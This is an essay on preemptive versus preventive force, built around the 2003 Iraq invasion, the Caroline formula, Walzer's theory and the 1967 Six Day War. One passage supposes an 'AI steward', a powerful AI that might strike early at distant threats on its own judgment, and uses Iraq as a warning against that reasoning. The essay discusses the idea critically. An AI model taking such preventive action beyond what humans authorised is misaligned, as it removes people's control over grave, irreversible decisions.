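# Preventive and Preemptive Force: The 2003 Iraq War as a Precedent, for States and for an AI Steward

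## Preemptive and preventive force, and the war in Iraq

A state uses preemptive force when it strikes first because it believes an attack is imminent, meaning so close that waiting would remove its chance to defend itself. Preventive force is a first strike against a threat that is not imminent and may never materialise. The term "anticipatory force" covers both. Most lawyers and philosophers accept preemptive force in some form, but preventive force is much more contested. The dispute intensified after March 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction (WMD: nuclear, biological and chemical weapons) that Iraq turned out not to have.

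### From repelling an attack to stopping a rival's rise

The cases can be ordered by how far off the attack is. At one end, a state or its allies fight off an attack already under way, which is not anticipatory. A US-led coalition did this in 1991 when it drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

Preemptive force responds to an attack that is about to start. In June 1967, after Egypt had massed its forces on Israel's border and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel struck first, attacking the Egyptian air force. Many scholars treat this as the classic preemptive strike, though a few doubt that an Egyptian attack was imminent.

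The legal scholar Ashley Deeks (2015) describes a harder case in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*. A government has concrete intelligence that another state is about to hand nuclear weapons to a terrorist group, and it bombs the store before the handover. No attack is under way yet, but this may be the last chance to stop one. Whether the strike counts as preemptive depends on whether the attack itself must be close, or only the end of the chance to prevent it. Much of the later argument depends on that ambiguity.

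Beyond this point, force is plainly preventive. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq, when Iraq had no nuclear weapon and had made no tangible threat to use one. Other governments condemned the raid. In 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly complete reactor near al Kibar in Syria, which was also some way from producing bomb material, and hardly any government objected. In the most extreme cases, the target is a rival's growing strength in general. In May 1954 a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that President Eisenhower consider deliberately bringing on war with the Soviet Union before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. That autumn he approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war.

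A state's certainty about the attack and its freedom to choose war both change along the line. As Deeks notes, a state that acts at the near end must be virtually sure when, where and by whom it will be attacked, while a state at the far end may know none of these. The strategist Colin Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, points out that in preemption the enemy has already decided on war, whereas a preventive war is "a war of discretion". Gray, who thinks preventive war is occasionally right, adds a still weaker category, precautionary war, in which the attacker has no firm belief that a threat is brewing and acts on the suspicion that one might emerge some day.

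Writers use these terms differently. Deeks, for example, reserves "anticipatory" for the strictest cases, which this report calls preemptive, and uses "pre-emptive" for the harder intermediate cases.

### Necessity and proportionality

However near or distant the attack is, force is justified only if it is also necessary and proportionate. It is necessary if no less harmful means would avert the threat, and proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it averts.

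An attack can meet the test of necessity but fail the test of proportionality, or the reverse. Suppose only an air raid could stop a reactor from producing bomb fuel. The raid is necessary, but it may be disproportionate if the reactor is running and the raid would spread fallout over a city. A raid on an empty building might harm nobody but still be unnecessary, because an inspector could have sealed the door.

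Deeks quotes a High-level Panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General, which said in 2004 that a threatened state may use force if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the action is proportionate.

Both conditions are harder to meet the further off the threat is. A state that sees missiles being fuelled has minutes to act and few options, while one that fears a weapon five years from now has time for sanctions, inspections, bargaining and deterrence, and must show that all of these would fail. A distant attack is also less certain, which reduces the expected harm that a war would avert. A one-in-twenty chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths. A war that would kill 20,000 people to remove that chance would be expected to kill more people than it saved, even though the attack itself would kill far more.

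Even ordinary self-defence requires some prediction. Deeks observes that a state that has already been attacked needs to use force only if the attacker would strike again, which is also a prediction. But that attacker has already shown that it is willing to attack, and a state starting a preventive war lacks that evidence about its target.

### What the UN Charter permits

The main legal rules are in the 1945 Charter of the United Nations. Article 2(4) requires every member, in its dealings with other states, to refrain from "the threat or use of force against the territorial integrity or ...", and from any other threat or use of force that conflicts with the purposes of the UN.

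Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence, preserving the "inherent right" of states to defend themselves or one another "if an armed attack occurs". This right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace, and states must report its use to the Council immediately.

The other lawful basis for force is authorisation by the Council. The Council has fifteen members, and the five permanent ones can veto its decisions. Under Article 39 it determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then impose measures short of force, such as economic sanctions (Article 41), or take military action if it considers those measures inadequate (Article 42). A "threat to the peace" need not involve any attack, so the Council can authorise even preventive force, and Deeks reports that nobody disputes this. The High-level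 Panel advised states with good arguments for preventive action to bring those arguments to the Council.

The dispute is about when a state may use force without the Security Council's authorization. Read literally, the Charter's phrase "if an armed attack occurs" means that a state must wait until it is attacked. Many lawyers reply that the right of self-defence, which the Charter calls "inherent", is older than the Charter and includes defence against an imminent attack, the standard that American and British diplomats discussed after the *Caroline* incident of 1837. Deeks describes two minority views, one that a state must always wait to be attacked and the other that it may use even preventive force without the Council's authorization.

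### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Chemical weapons were among the weapons at issue in 2003, and Iraq had used them during its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraqi forces fired or dropped more than 100,000 chemical munitions, chiefly against Iranian troops and Iraq's own Kurdish population, according to the report that the CIA (2004) published after the 2003 invasion. In August 1990 President Saddam Hussein's army invaded Kuwait. The UN Security Council authorised member states to use "all necessary means" to reverse the invasion, and a coalition drove Iraqi forces out early the next year.

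UN Security Council *Resolution 687* set the terms of a formal ceasefire on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to accept the destruction or removal, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to give up any nuclear weapons work, declare everything it held within fifteen days and admit inspectors. The embargo on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April, according to the *Chronology of Main Events* kept by UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected the chemical, biological and missile sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear sites.

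The inspections ran for more than seven years, despite repeated obstruction. According to UNSCOM, Iraq announced on 31 October 1998 that it would end all dealings with the commission. The inspectors left on 11 November and returned on 17 November, after Iraq gave way. From 16 to 19 December, American and British forces bombed Iraq to "degrade and diminish" its WMD capacity (*UNSCOM Era Apparently Ended by American and British Bombardment*, *Disarmament Diplomacy*, 1999). For almost four years afterward, outside governments had no weapons inspectors in Iraq to check their suspicions.

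On 11 September 2001 members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist terrorist network, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Investigators found no Iraqi role in the attacks, but the attacks changed how President George W. Bush and his advisers saw the risk of waiting. Their National Security Strategy, published in September 2002, claimed a right to use force against serious threats before they become imminent. Commentators call this policy the Bush doctrine. That month Bush told the UN that it should enforce its resolutions on Iraq, and strongly implied that the United States would act if the UN did not.

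The Council responded on 8 November 2002 by unanimously adopting Resolution 1441. *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (United Nations, 2002) includes the full text and the members' statements. The Council found Iraq in breach of the 1991 terms, gave it "a final opportunity to comply", and recalled its warnings of "serious consequences". According to *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply* (American Society of International Law), lawyers widely took that phrase to include armed force. The wording allowed members to vote for the resolution while disagreeing about who would decide whether to use force. If the inspectors reported a violation, the Council was to meet and consider the situation. The French representative welcomed this two-stage procedure because it removed any "automaticity" in the use of force. The American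 representative said that nothing in the text stopped a state from defending itself against Iraq or from enforcing UN resolutions.

Inspectors returned on 27 November. The Arms Control Association, in *Disarming Saddam*, counts more than 900 inspections at more than 500 sites by the following March. The inspectors did not find that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, or that it had revived its nuclear programme. They also reported that Iraq was cooperating more but still not adequately answering questions about its past weapons.

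On 24 February 2003 France and Russia proposed to continue the inspections with more staff, a list of defined tasks and a progress report after 120 days. The proposal bears on necessity because it offered a less harmful means with a set date for reporting progress. The Council did not adopt it. The United States, Britain and Spain sought a resolution with a deadline of 17 March, but gave up the vote when they could not win enough support. Bush then told Saddam and his sons to leave Iraq within 48 hours. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began on 19 March. When Bush announced the end of major combat operations on 1 May, American forces had found no WMD.

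The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, found no weapons stockpiles, only a small number of old, abandoned munitions. It concluded in the CIA's report that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Charles Duelfer, who led the final stage of the search, told the US Senate that Iraq had also destroyed its biological stockpile and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war (Kerr, *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*).

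The group did judge, in the *Regime Strategic Intent* part of its findings, that Saddam wanted to rebuild his WMD capability once sanctions ended, although he had no written plan for doing so. It also thought that Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. Iraq was therefore a possible future threat if sanctions ended, but it did not have the weapons that the public case for war had said it already had.

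### Why officials said "preemptive" and most scholars say "preventive"

Officials had a good reason to prefer the word "preemption", because most governments already accepted that form of anticipatory force. The 2002 National Security Strategy presented the policy as an application of "long-standing principles of self-defense", and in the same passage allowed for force where "uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". It argued that terrorists and governments with WMD might give no visible warning, so the old idea of imminence had to be broadened.

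The war was preventive in the ordinary sense of the word. Washington had no evidence that Iraq was about to attack anyone, and Bush himself called the Iraqi government "a grave and gathering danger", which describes a threat that is not yet imminent. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argued in *The Myth of Preemption* (2003) that the administration had mischaracterised its own policy. *Preemption in Iraq*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, argued that there was a strong case for a preventive war, and noted that "preemptive" was the administration's label. Since people on both sides of the policy question called the war preventive, the classification does not depend on opposing it.

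Before the invasion, the Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003) suggested that Iraq would be the first preventive war a democracy had ever fought. That claim is hard to accept without qualification, because Gray finds a preventive motive in nearly every war. It was more unusual for an elected government to argue publicly for preventive war before starting one.

Bush also argued that the Security Council's resolutions of 1990 and 1991 were still in effect and already authorised force to disarm Iraq. On that view, the invasion enforced a ceasefire that Iraq had broken, so it was neither preemptive nor preventive and needed no new theory of self-defence. France, however, had voted for Resolution 1441 on the understanding that the Council would have to meet again before force was used. Even if the American argument were sound, it would settle only whether the war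 was lawful, not whether Iraq was dangerous enough in 2003 to justify a war.

The label still matters in practice. Israeli officials called their June 2025 attack on Iran preemptive, and the American and Israeli governments said the same of the war they began against Iran in February 2026.

The Iraq case now comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence. An AI steward would be a very capable AI system with assumed good aims that people entrust with protecting civilisation from catastrophe. It might detect the early signs of an engineered pandemic or a dangerous rival system years before any attack, when the threat would be easiest to stop. The argument for letting it act then closely resembles the 2002 argument that it may be too late to act once a threat is imminent. Iraq is a well-documented case of a powerful government that followed this reasoning and was wrong about the threat.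 Better intelligence might have prevented that mistake, but it is less clear that it would answer the other objections to the war, such as the harm to people who had threatened nobody or the example the war set for other states.

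## The view that only an imminent attack justifies striking first

Many lawyers hold that a state may strike first only when an attack on it is imminent. On this view all preventive force is wrong unless the Security Council authorises it, however terrible the feared weapon is. The idea dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote that the danger "must be immediate" (Noam Lubell, *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, 2014). Modern lawyers usually start from an incident in 1837, when British forces burned a steamboat on the Niagara River.

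### The raid on the *Caroline*

In December 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island, British territory in the Niagara River. Many Americans across the river sympathised with them, and a steamboat called the *Caroline* brought them men and supplies from New York State. Thomas Oakley recounts what followed in *Through the Looking Glass*, a 2020 article on the law of self-defence. The British apparently asked the governor of New York for help and got none. Their commander, Colonel McNab, decided that destroying the boat would deprive the rebels of supplies and of their means of reaching the Canadian mainland. On the night of 29 December his men boarded the *Caroline* at Fort Schlosser, on the American side, set it on fire and let it drift towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died in the raid.

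Britain called the raid self-defence. Daniel Webster, the new US Secretary of State, rejected that claim in a letter of 24 April 1841 to Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington. Webster agreed that nations have a right to defend themselves. But he argued that a state committing hostile acts on the territory of a country at peace had to show "a clear and absolute necessity" that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

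In July 1842 Webster sent an extract from this letter to Lord Ashburton, a special British envoy. Ashburton accepted the principle, argued that the raid had satisfied it, and regretted that Britain had not explained itself and apologised at the time. Webster restated the principle on 6 August and let the matter drop, although the two governments had not agreed on whether the raid satisfied it.

Webster's test is severe partly because he was the complaining party and wrote a test he thought Britain could not meet. The boat was already supplying armed rebels who occupied British territory, so the raid was also not purely anticipatory. Chris O’Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against ‘imminent’ armed attacks*, agrees with Craig Forcese, the historian of the affair, that the British were probably responding to an attack already in progress. The raid is therefore a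 weak precedent for striking someone who has not yet attacked, and the test gets most of its authority from the courts and governments that later adopted it.

### What each of Webster's phrases requires

Webster put the burden of proof on the state that used force by requiring Britain to "show" the necessity. The necessity also had to be one of *self-defence*, which excludes force for revenge or for some wider advantage.

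Webster applied the word "instant" to the need to act, not to the attack, although O'Meara notes that a British Attorney General misquoted him on this point in 2017. The difference matters because the need to act may be instant even when the attack is months away. Deeks uses the example of a government that is about to hand a nuclear weapon to terrorists.

"Overwhelming" means that the need must be grave enough to outweigh another country's right to be left alone. A few lawyers have taken this to mean that the survival of the state striking first must be at stake. James Green finds in *The Ratione Temporis Elements of Self-Defence*, a study of timing in the law of self-defence, that states have never held one another to that standard.

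Webster explained in the letter what he meant by "no choice of means." Britain had to show that a warning to the people on board would have been useless, that its men could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the boat would not have been enough. Modern lawyers are a little more lenient. According to Green, a state must have had no *reasonable* alternative, and it need not first try negotiations that would plainly fail.

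Hardly any government could satisfy "no moment for deliberation" if the phrase were taken literally. McNab weighed the advantages of the raid before ordering it, and Israel's cabinet argued for days before the strike of June 1967. The phrase makes more sense if it means that there is no time to try anything else, such as an appeal to the Security Council.

Webster added that Britain must have done "nothing unreasonable or excessive", since the necessity that justified the act also limited it. This is the origin of the modern requirement of proportionality. A state may use as much force as it needs to stop the attack, but it must then stop. Green notes that this may be more force than the attacker used.

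### The Nuremberg judgment on Norway

At the Nuremberg trial of the leading Nazis, the defence argued that Germany had needed to invade Norway in April 1940 to forestall an Allied landing there. The tribunal applied Webster's formula and rejected the argument. The judges found that Germany had planned the invasion at most to prevent an Allied occupation "at some future date", not to forestall "an imminent Allied landing". They also did not accept that Germany alone could judge whether it had needed to act.

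The ruling supports this view more strongly because Britain and France had made plans for operations in Norway, and the tribunal still held that a future danger did not justify the invasion. But imminence was not the only issue in the case, because German naval commanders had also wanted Norwegian bases for their war against Britain. O'Meara adds that the judges were deciding whether individuals were guilty under the law as it stood before the UN Charter.

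### Must an attack have occurred?

Article 51 of the 1945 UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers who read those words strictly think they ended any right to strike first. The jurist Josef Kunz said in 1947 that an imminent attack "does not suffice". On this reading, the drafters meant to reduce the occasions on which a state could decide for itself to use force, and an exception to a general ban on force should be narrow. Supporters also point out that few governments since 1945 have claimed a right to strike first, and that other governments have often rejected the claim. The strict rule is also easier to apply, because outsiders can usually establish whether an attack has happened but may never learn whether one was coming.

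The strict reading allows a state to respond before missiles land. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli lawyer, coined the term "interceptive self-defence" for force against an attack to which the other side has irrevocably committed itself. Lubell thinks the term obscures whether the attack has already begun. If missiles are in the air and nobody can recall them, it has begun, and Article 51 applies in the ordinary way. But a commander can still turn back troops who are marching towards the border, so a strike on them is anticipatory however certain the attack looks.

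Other lawyers believe that the older customary right to use force against an imminent attack survived the Charter. The British lawyer Derek Bowett defended this position in the 1950s. Article 51 says that nothing in the Charter shall "impair the inherent right" of self-defence, and he argued that in 1945 this right included action against an imminent danger. Some who share his view add that the article says "if", not "if and only if". Green finds that argument dubious and thinks the French text provides a better one. The French text is equally authoritative, and it refers to a state that is "l'objet d'une agression armée" (the object of armed aggression), which could perhaps describe a state about to be attacked. But I suspect that most people, lawyers included, are persuaded by the absurdity of telling a government to wait for an attack it can see coming.

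The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, but governments gave different reasons for objecting. Green reports that Brazil, Pakistan and the Soviet Union objected to any force used before an attack, while Ireland, Sierra Leone and Niger objected that Iraq had posed no imminent threat. The reaction can therefore support either a ban on all force before an attack or an exception for imminent attacks. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has twice declined to decide whether that exception exists. Most scholars now accept it, but many governments do not, and both Green and O'Meara regard the law as unsettled.

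Those who accept a right to strike first against an imminent attack set two conditions for calling it imminent. As Lubell describes them, the attack must be specific and identifiable, and it must be close in time. These conditions can be hard to meet, as a European Union inquiry into the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia shows. The investigators thought that Russian troops near the border might have posed an abstract danger to Georgia, but they did not find enough evidence that a Russian attack was imminent.

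### What the 2004 panel said about more distant threats

Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, announced the High-level Panel in September 2003, six months after the invasion of Iraq. In his note to the panel's report, he recalled telling the General Assembly that its members were deeply divided over what threatened them and when to use force.

The panel accepted force against imminent attacks. Its example of a threat that is "not imminent but still claimed to be real" was a state that acquires the capability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. The panel said that a government that fears such a state should take its evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refuses to authorise force, the panel reasoned, there will by definition be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment, and the Council can consider force again later. The panel thought that the Council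 might have to act earlier than it had in the past in what a United Nations press release called "nightmare scenarios", such as terrorists with WMD.

A distant attack does not "by definition" leave time for other measures, because those measures may stop working before the attack comes. Years before anyone plans to use a weapon, it may be hidden in a tunnel, or the reactor that supplies it may start running and become too dangerous to bomb. Some lawyers therefore no longer treat the date of the attack as decisive.

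### Imminence as one part of necessity

Oakley, a US Army lawyer who was teaching at West Point when he wrote his 2020 article, thinks his colleagues have misread Webster. He argues that Webster's test was always about necessity and that imminence is only one consideration. He restates the test as three conditions. Someone must threaten or commit an armed attack, or "measures tantamount" to one. Alternatives to force must have failed or be impracticable. And competent intelligence must indicate that the state needs to use force now to protect its national security interests.

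The British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem had already moved in this direction in 2012, in sixteen principles on self-defence against terrorists and other armed groups. His eighth principle lists five things to consider in deciding whether an attack is imminent:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would continue a pattern of armed activity
- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would do
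- whether the state will have another chance to defend itself effectively with less harm to others

Bethlehem did not say how much weight each factor carries. The United States adopted the list in 2016, and Britain and Australia did so in 2017. O'Meara calls this approach "contextual imminence" and concludes that it has made imminence mean the same thing as necessity. The approach allows a state to act in its last window of opportunity, even if the attack is some way off.

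O'Meara still requires that the state have positively identified a future attack and that force be the only reasonable way to stop it. He rules out force against a latent threat, however grave. Oakley goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), published a few weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. He argues that a state may sometimes act without intelligence of any particular strike, if its enemy will soon be so well armed that the state could not attack it without unacceptable harm. He calls this "the logic of preventive self-defense" and gives it "genuine legal weight".

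That doctrine differs from Webster's and is hard to reconcile with the case law. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Article 51 does not allow force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its limits. Oakley also borrows Dinstein's idea of an irrevocable commitment, but Dinstein was writing about a state that has committed itself to an attack. Building an arsenal does not commit a state to attack, because it may want the weapons for deterrence or prestige, or to bargain them away.

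Iraq in 2003 shows how much the difference matters. The invasion fails the strict reading because Iraq had not attacked, and it fails the customary reading and O'Meara's version because nobody had identified an attack that Iraq was preparing. The answer is less clear under Oakley's conditions. Washington believed that Iraq had the weapons, and could cite Iraq's past wars and years of obstruction. Its case that there was no alternative to force would still have been weak, since inspectors were working in the country, but much of the argument would have depended on intelligence that was wrong. Britain and Australia did not rely on self-defence in their formal letters to the Security Council, and Green reads the American letter as basing its legal case mainly on the Council's earlier resolutions.

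Critics of the looser approach worry that a government can always claim that now is its last chance to act. In November 2015 the Security Council affirmed that Islamic State, a jihadist group then fighting in Syria and Iraq, was able to carry out further attacks and intended to do so. O'Meara reports that the lawyer Marc Weller responded by describing the "permanent imminence" of attacks. If an attack is always imminent, the imminence requirement no longer limits when a state may act. The evidence is also often secret. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and President Trump said that Soleimani had been planning imminent attacks. Trump later said the targets were four embassies, but his defence secretary disputed that intelligence supported this. Oakley notes that the formal American letter to the UN instead cited a series of past Iranian attacks.

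Oakley replies that a government willing to invent a need to strike could just as easily invent an imminent attack. That is true of a dishonest government, but having to name the expected attack is more likely to restrain a government that is honest but frightened.

### A hidden weapon may give no warning

The most serious difficulty for the view is that its rule seems to fail where the harm would be greatest. Unlike an army massing on a border, a terrorist group with a smuggled nuclear device may give no warning. If it gives none, a government that waits for signs of an imminent attack will not act before the explosion.

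Lubell separates two problems that officials tend to treat as one. With terrorism, nobody knows who will attack or when. A government that learns of a particular plot can apply the imminence test as it would to a hostile army. If it knows of no plot, it does not know whom to strike, and relaxing the test would not help it find out. In 2003 American officials feared that Iraq might one day arm terrorists, but they could not identify a planned attack.

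WMD are a hard case because of the scale of the harm they can do. Lubell accepts that a government may reasonably act on less certainty when the stakes are higher. For example, it might require 95 per cent confidence before striking to stop an ordinary attack, but 80 per cent to stop a nuclear one.

The scale of the threatened attack cannot be the only consideration, though. If a war would kill 20,000 people and would certainly prevent an attack that would kill 100,000, it saves lives on average only if the attack is more than 20 per cent likely. If the attack would kill two million, the probability need only be above 1 per cent. A government could argue that almost any hostile state with a weapons laboratory meets that threshold, and in about 99 of every 100 wars fought at odds close to 1 per cent, it would be fighting a country that was not going to attack.

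Someone who cares only about the average number of deaths might accept those wars. A defender of imminence has to answer either that nobody can tell a 1 per cent risk from a risk of one in ten thousand, or that it is wrong to kill people in ninety-nine countries to stop an attack from the hundredth. Lubell relies mainly on the uncertainty. He insists that a government can act with less confidence when the threat is graver, but must still identify a specific attack. He also warns that governments may be too ready to risk a false positive (a reported or predicted threat that does not exist), because most of the people who die from that mistake live abroad.

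The remaining case is one in which a government has good evidence of a specific attack that is still far off, but the last chance to stop it is about to pass. O'Meara would allow force here. Lubell grants that the case is possible in theory but doubts that the evidence would ever be good enough, because much more can change in three years than in three days. The International Court of Justice said in 1997 that a distant peril can count as "imminent" if it is certain to occur. But that case concerned a dam on the Danube, and a dam's effects are easier to predict than a government's decisions.

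The two lawyers disagree less than they seem to, because both demand evidence that few governments could produce years before an attack. A state that follows the imminence rule may one day suffer an attack it could have prevented. The rule's defenders have to argue that this is better than the larger number of mistaken wars a looser rule would allow.

### What imminence does

Imminence matters partly because it provides evidence that an attack is coming. A state that is about to attack has to move troops, fuel missiles or send orders, and other governments can examine the traces afterwards. Imminence also helps to show that alternatives have run out, since little time is left for sanctions or talks.

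In principle a government could prove both of these things earlier, as the lawyers who treat imminence as part of necessity want it to. But waiting also gives the other side time to change its mind. Leaders lose office or lose their nerve, and some were only bluffing. In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb them. Lubell observes that there did not appear to be any specific attack that would have justified self-defence. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and within two weeks the Soviet Union had agreed to remove the missiles.

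The blockade was itself a dangerous use of force, and the crisis could have ended in nuclear war, so the episode does not prove that waiting is safe. Waiting also becomes riskier as an enemy prepares, and the political philosopher Michael Walzer thinks Webster's formula makes a threatened state wait too long.

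## Walzer's view that a sufficient threat is enough

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, places anticipatory force on a spectrum. It runs from Webster's test, which he compares to throwing up one's arms at the last minute, to preventive war against a distant danger. He draws the line between just and unjust first strikes between these two ends, at what he calls a "sufficient threat". In his view, a state may strike before an attack is imminent, but only at an enemy that is already threatening it.

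### The balance of power and the Spanish throne

From the seventeenth century onwards, European governments fought wars to preserve the balance of power, a rough equality that kept any one state from dominating the others. The English philosopher Francis Bacon advised rulers to watch constantly for any neighbour gaining so much territory or trade that it became more able to harm them. He thought a ruler who saw this happening could attack first, because "just fear" of an imminent danger was a lawful cause of war. Bacon was already using "imminent" loosely, since the danger he had in mind could be years away.

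Walzer reduces the argument to two claims. The first is that the balance of power protects Europe's liberty, so it is worth defending even at some sacrifice. The second is that fighting early requires less sacrifice than fighting later, when the war will be larger and the odds worse. The British statesman Edmund Burke raised the main objection in 1760, writing that the balance had preserved Europe's liberty but had caused "innumerable and fruitless wars". Power is always shifting, so a ruler who accepts the two claims will always have a reason to fight someone. Walzer finds both sides plausible and doubts that anyone could settle the matter by weighing harms against benefits, because that would require knowing how the wars that nobody fought would have turned out.

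The standard example in the eighteenth century was the War of the Spanish Succession. The king of Spain, the last of his line, died in 1700, and his throne went to the Duke of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Louis had been openly expansionist for years, and he refused to promise that Anjou would never inherit the French throne too. An alliance led by Britain went to war to stop Louis from dominating Europe.

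The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, writing in the 1750s, built his criteria for a just preventive war around this case. A state could use force if its neighbour had shown signs of injustice, greed or ambition, was about to become much more powerful, and refused to give guarantees. But looking back, Vattel thought the allies had been too suspicious. His criteria are probably too loose if they permit a war that he came to doubt.

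Walzer thinks they fail because none of them shows that Louis meant to attack. A state can become more powerful without planning to, and the Spanish had invited Anjou for reasons of their own. Louis's refusal to make promises showed at most what he hoped for. Britain could have formed a closer alliance with Austria and waited to see what he did.

Walzer's main objection to preventive wars concerns the people they kill, not how many such wars there would be. An army that has taken up positions for an attack is carrying out an aggressive plan, so the state it threatens may fight its soldiers. In a preventive war, the other side's soldiers "may or may not represent a distant danger", and when the fighting starts they are doing what any country's soldiers may legitimately do. The philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects this account of who may be attacked, and argues in *The Sources and Status of Just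 War Principles* that some of Walzer's principles do not follow from individual rights.

### What makes a threat sufficient

Walzer also thinks that Webster's test permits almost nothing. Even a shameless aggressor would hardly claim that his victim had a duty to stand still until the first blow landed. Real crises often leave days or weeks for deliberation, and outsiders tend to sympathise with the threatened country well before the last moment. He therefore proposes three conditions, each of which tightens one of Vattel's:

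- The enemy has a manifest intent to injure. Past signs of greed or ambition are not enough, and the signs must be current and specific.
- The enemy is actively preparing, to a degree that makes the intent a real danger. A general growth in power does not count.
- Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk. A refusal to give guarantees about the future does not show this.

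Walzer mostly describes what does not count as a sufficient threat. Boasts and rants by political leaders do not count unless some material act accompanies them. An ordinary arms race does not count unless one side breaks a limit that both had accepted, formally or tacitly. Insults and provocations never justify war. Even small acts of violence may show that a government wants to keep a quarrel limited. Alliances, mobilisations, troop movements and blockades count only in some circumstances.

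Walzer compares a state facing a sufficient threat to a man in a Western whose enemy has announced that he is coming to kill him. There are no police to call, so the hunted man may surprise his hunter if he can. The comparison is persuasive about intent because the hunter has announced his, but governments seldom make theirs so clear.

### From 14 May to 5 June 1967

Walzer's own example is the Six Day War. In mid-May 1967 Soviet officials spread a report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. UN observers quickly established that the report was false, but on 14 May Egypt put its forces on maximum alert and began sending troops into the Sinai peninsula, next to Israel. According to Ersun Kurtulus's *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (2007), on 16 May Egypt asked the UN peacekeepers in Sinai and Gaza to leave, and Israel began calling up its reserves. The peacekeepers started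 to withdraw on 18 May, and Israel ordered full mobilisation the next day. By then Egypt was making active preparations, but these could still have been meant to deter an attack on Syria.

On 22 May President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced that Egypt was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. The straits connect Israel's southern port to the Red Sea, and Israel had said for a decade that it would treat their closure as a cause for war. Walzer considers dating the war from that announcement but decides against it, because the Israeli cabinet was still debating whether to fight and because whoever starts the shooting has to justify that separately. On 23 May the cabinet postponed military action and sent the foreign minister, Abba Eban, to Washington, London and Paris.

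By Walzer's account, Nasser said on 29 May that if war came, Egypt's goal would be the destruction of Israel. Walzer takes this as strong evidence of intent, especially since he thinks Egypt's military moves had no narrower purpose. But Nasser did not say that Egypt would start a war. On 30 May King Hussein of Jordan agreed to put his army under Egyptian command if fighting broke out. Syria already had a similar agreement, and Iraq joined the alliance on 4 June. Israel attacked the next morning.

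The third condition matters most in Walzer's argument. Egypt could keep its large regular army on the border indefinitely, but Israel relied on reservists, whom it could not keep in uniform for long. Western governments were unwilling to force Egypt to back down. If nothing changed, Israel would have to send its reservists home while Egypt's army stayed on the border, able to attack at any time. Israelis were frightened enough to strip the food shops, and the authorities dug thousands of graves. Walzer says fear alone gives nobody a right to strike, but he thinks this fear was "just" because the danger was real and Nasser had created it on purpose.

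Walzer concedes that Egypt probably did not intend to attack first. Israel captured Egyptian plans for an invasion of the Negev desert, but he thinks these were meant for a counter-attack or some later date. Nasser would have been delighted to keep the Straits closed and his army in place without a war. Walzer still calls the Israeli strike "a clear case of legitimate anticipation". On his view, a state can therefore be the victim of aggression even if it has not been attacked and the other side is not planning to attack soon.

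Walzer (2004) was less careful in a talk on *Arguing About War*. He said that in a preemptive war the enemy's attack is "literally on its way", and gave Israel in 1967 as the classic example, which contradicts his 1977 concession. Clear examples are scarce. According to the Carnegie Council, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars in a century, including the 1967 war.

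### Objections to his reading of 1967

Kurtulus argues that the 1967 war was probably not preemptive. He finds that the crisis eased after 23 May. Egypt had almost stopped sending troops into Sinai, and its best armoured division was in defensive positions behind the mountain passes. A declassified CIA appraisal described the Egyptian deployment as defensive. The new alliance was also weaker than it looked. The Jordanian pact largely revived an agreement from 1950, and Nasser had called Hussein a CIA agent about four weeks before signing it.

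Kurtulus also lists diplomatic efforts still under way. The United States was trying to organise an international convoy through the Straits, the UN Secretary-General had proposed a pause of two or three weeks, and Egypt's vice-president was due in Washington on 7 June. He cites evidence that Israeli leaders worried mainly about the long-term collapse of their ability to deter attacks, which is a motive for preventive war. He calls his conclusion tentative because the minutes of prewar cabinet meetings were still classified.

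Much of this evidence counts against the claim that an Egyptian attack was imminent. It weakens Walzer's argument in the book less, because that argument assumes that no attack was coming. The unfinished diplomacy is a bigger problem for him, since his third condition requires that nothing short of fighting would be enough. Walzer thought the talks were only isolating Israel further, and Kurtulus admits that the proposals had limited international support. But Israel attacked two days before the Egyptian vice-president's visit, and it is hard to see how waiting two more days would have greatly increased the danger, unless Israel had lost the advantage of surprise.

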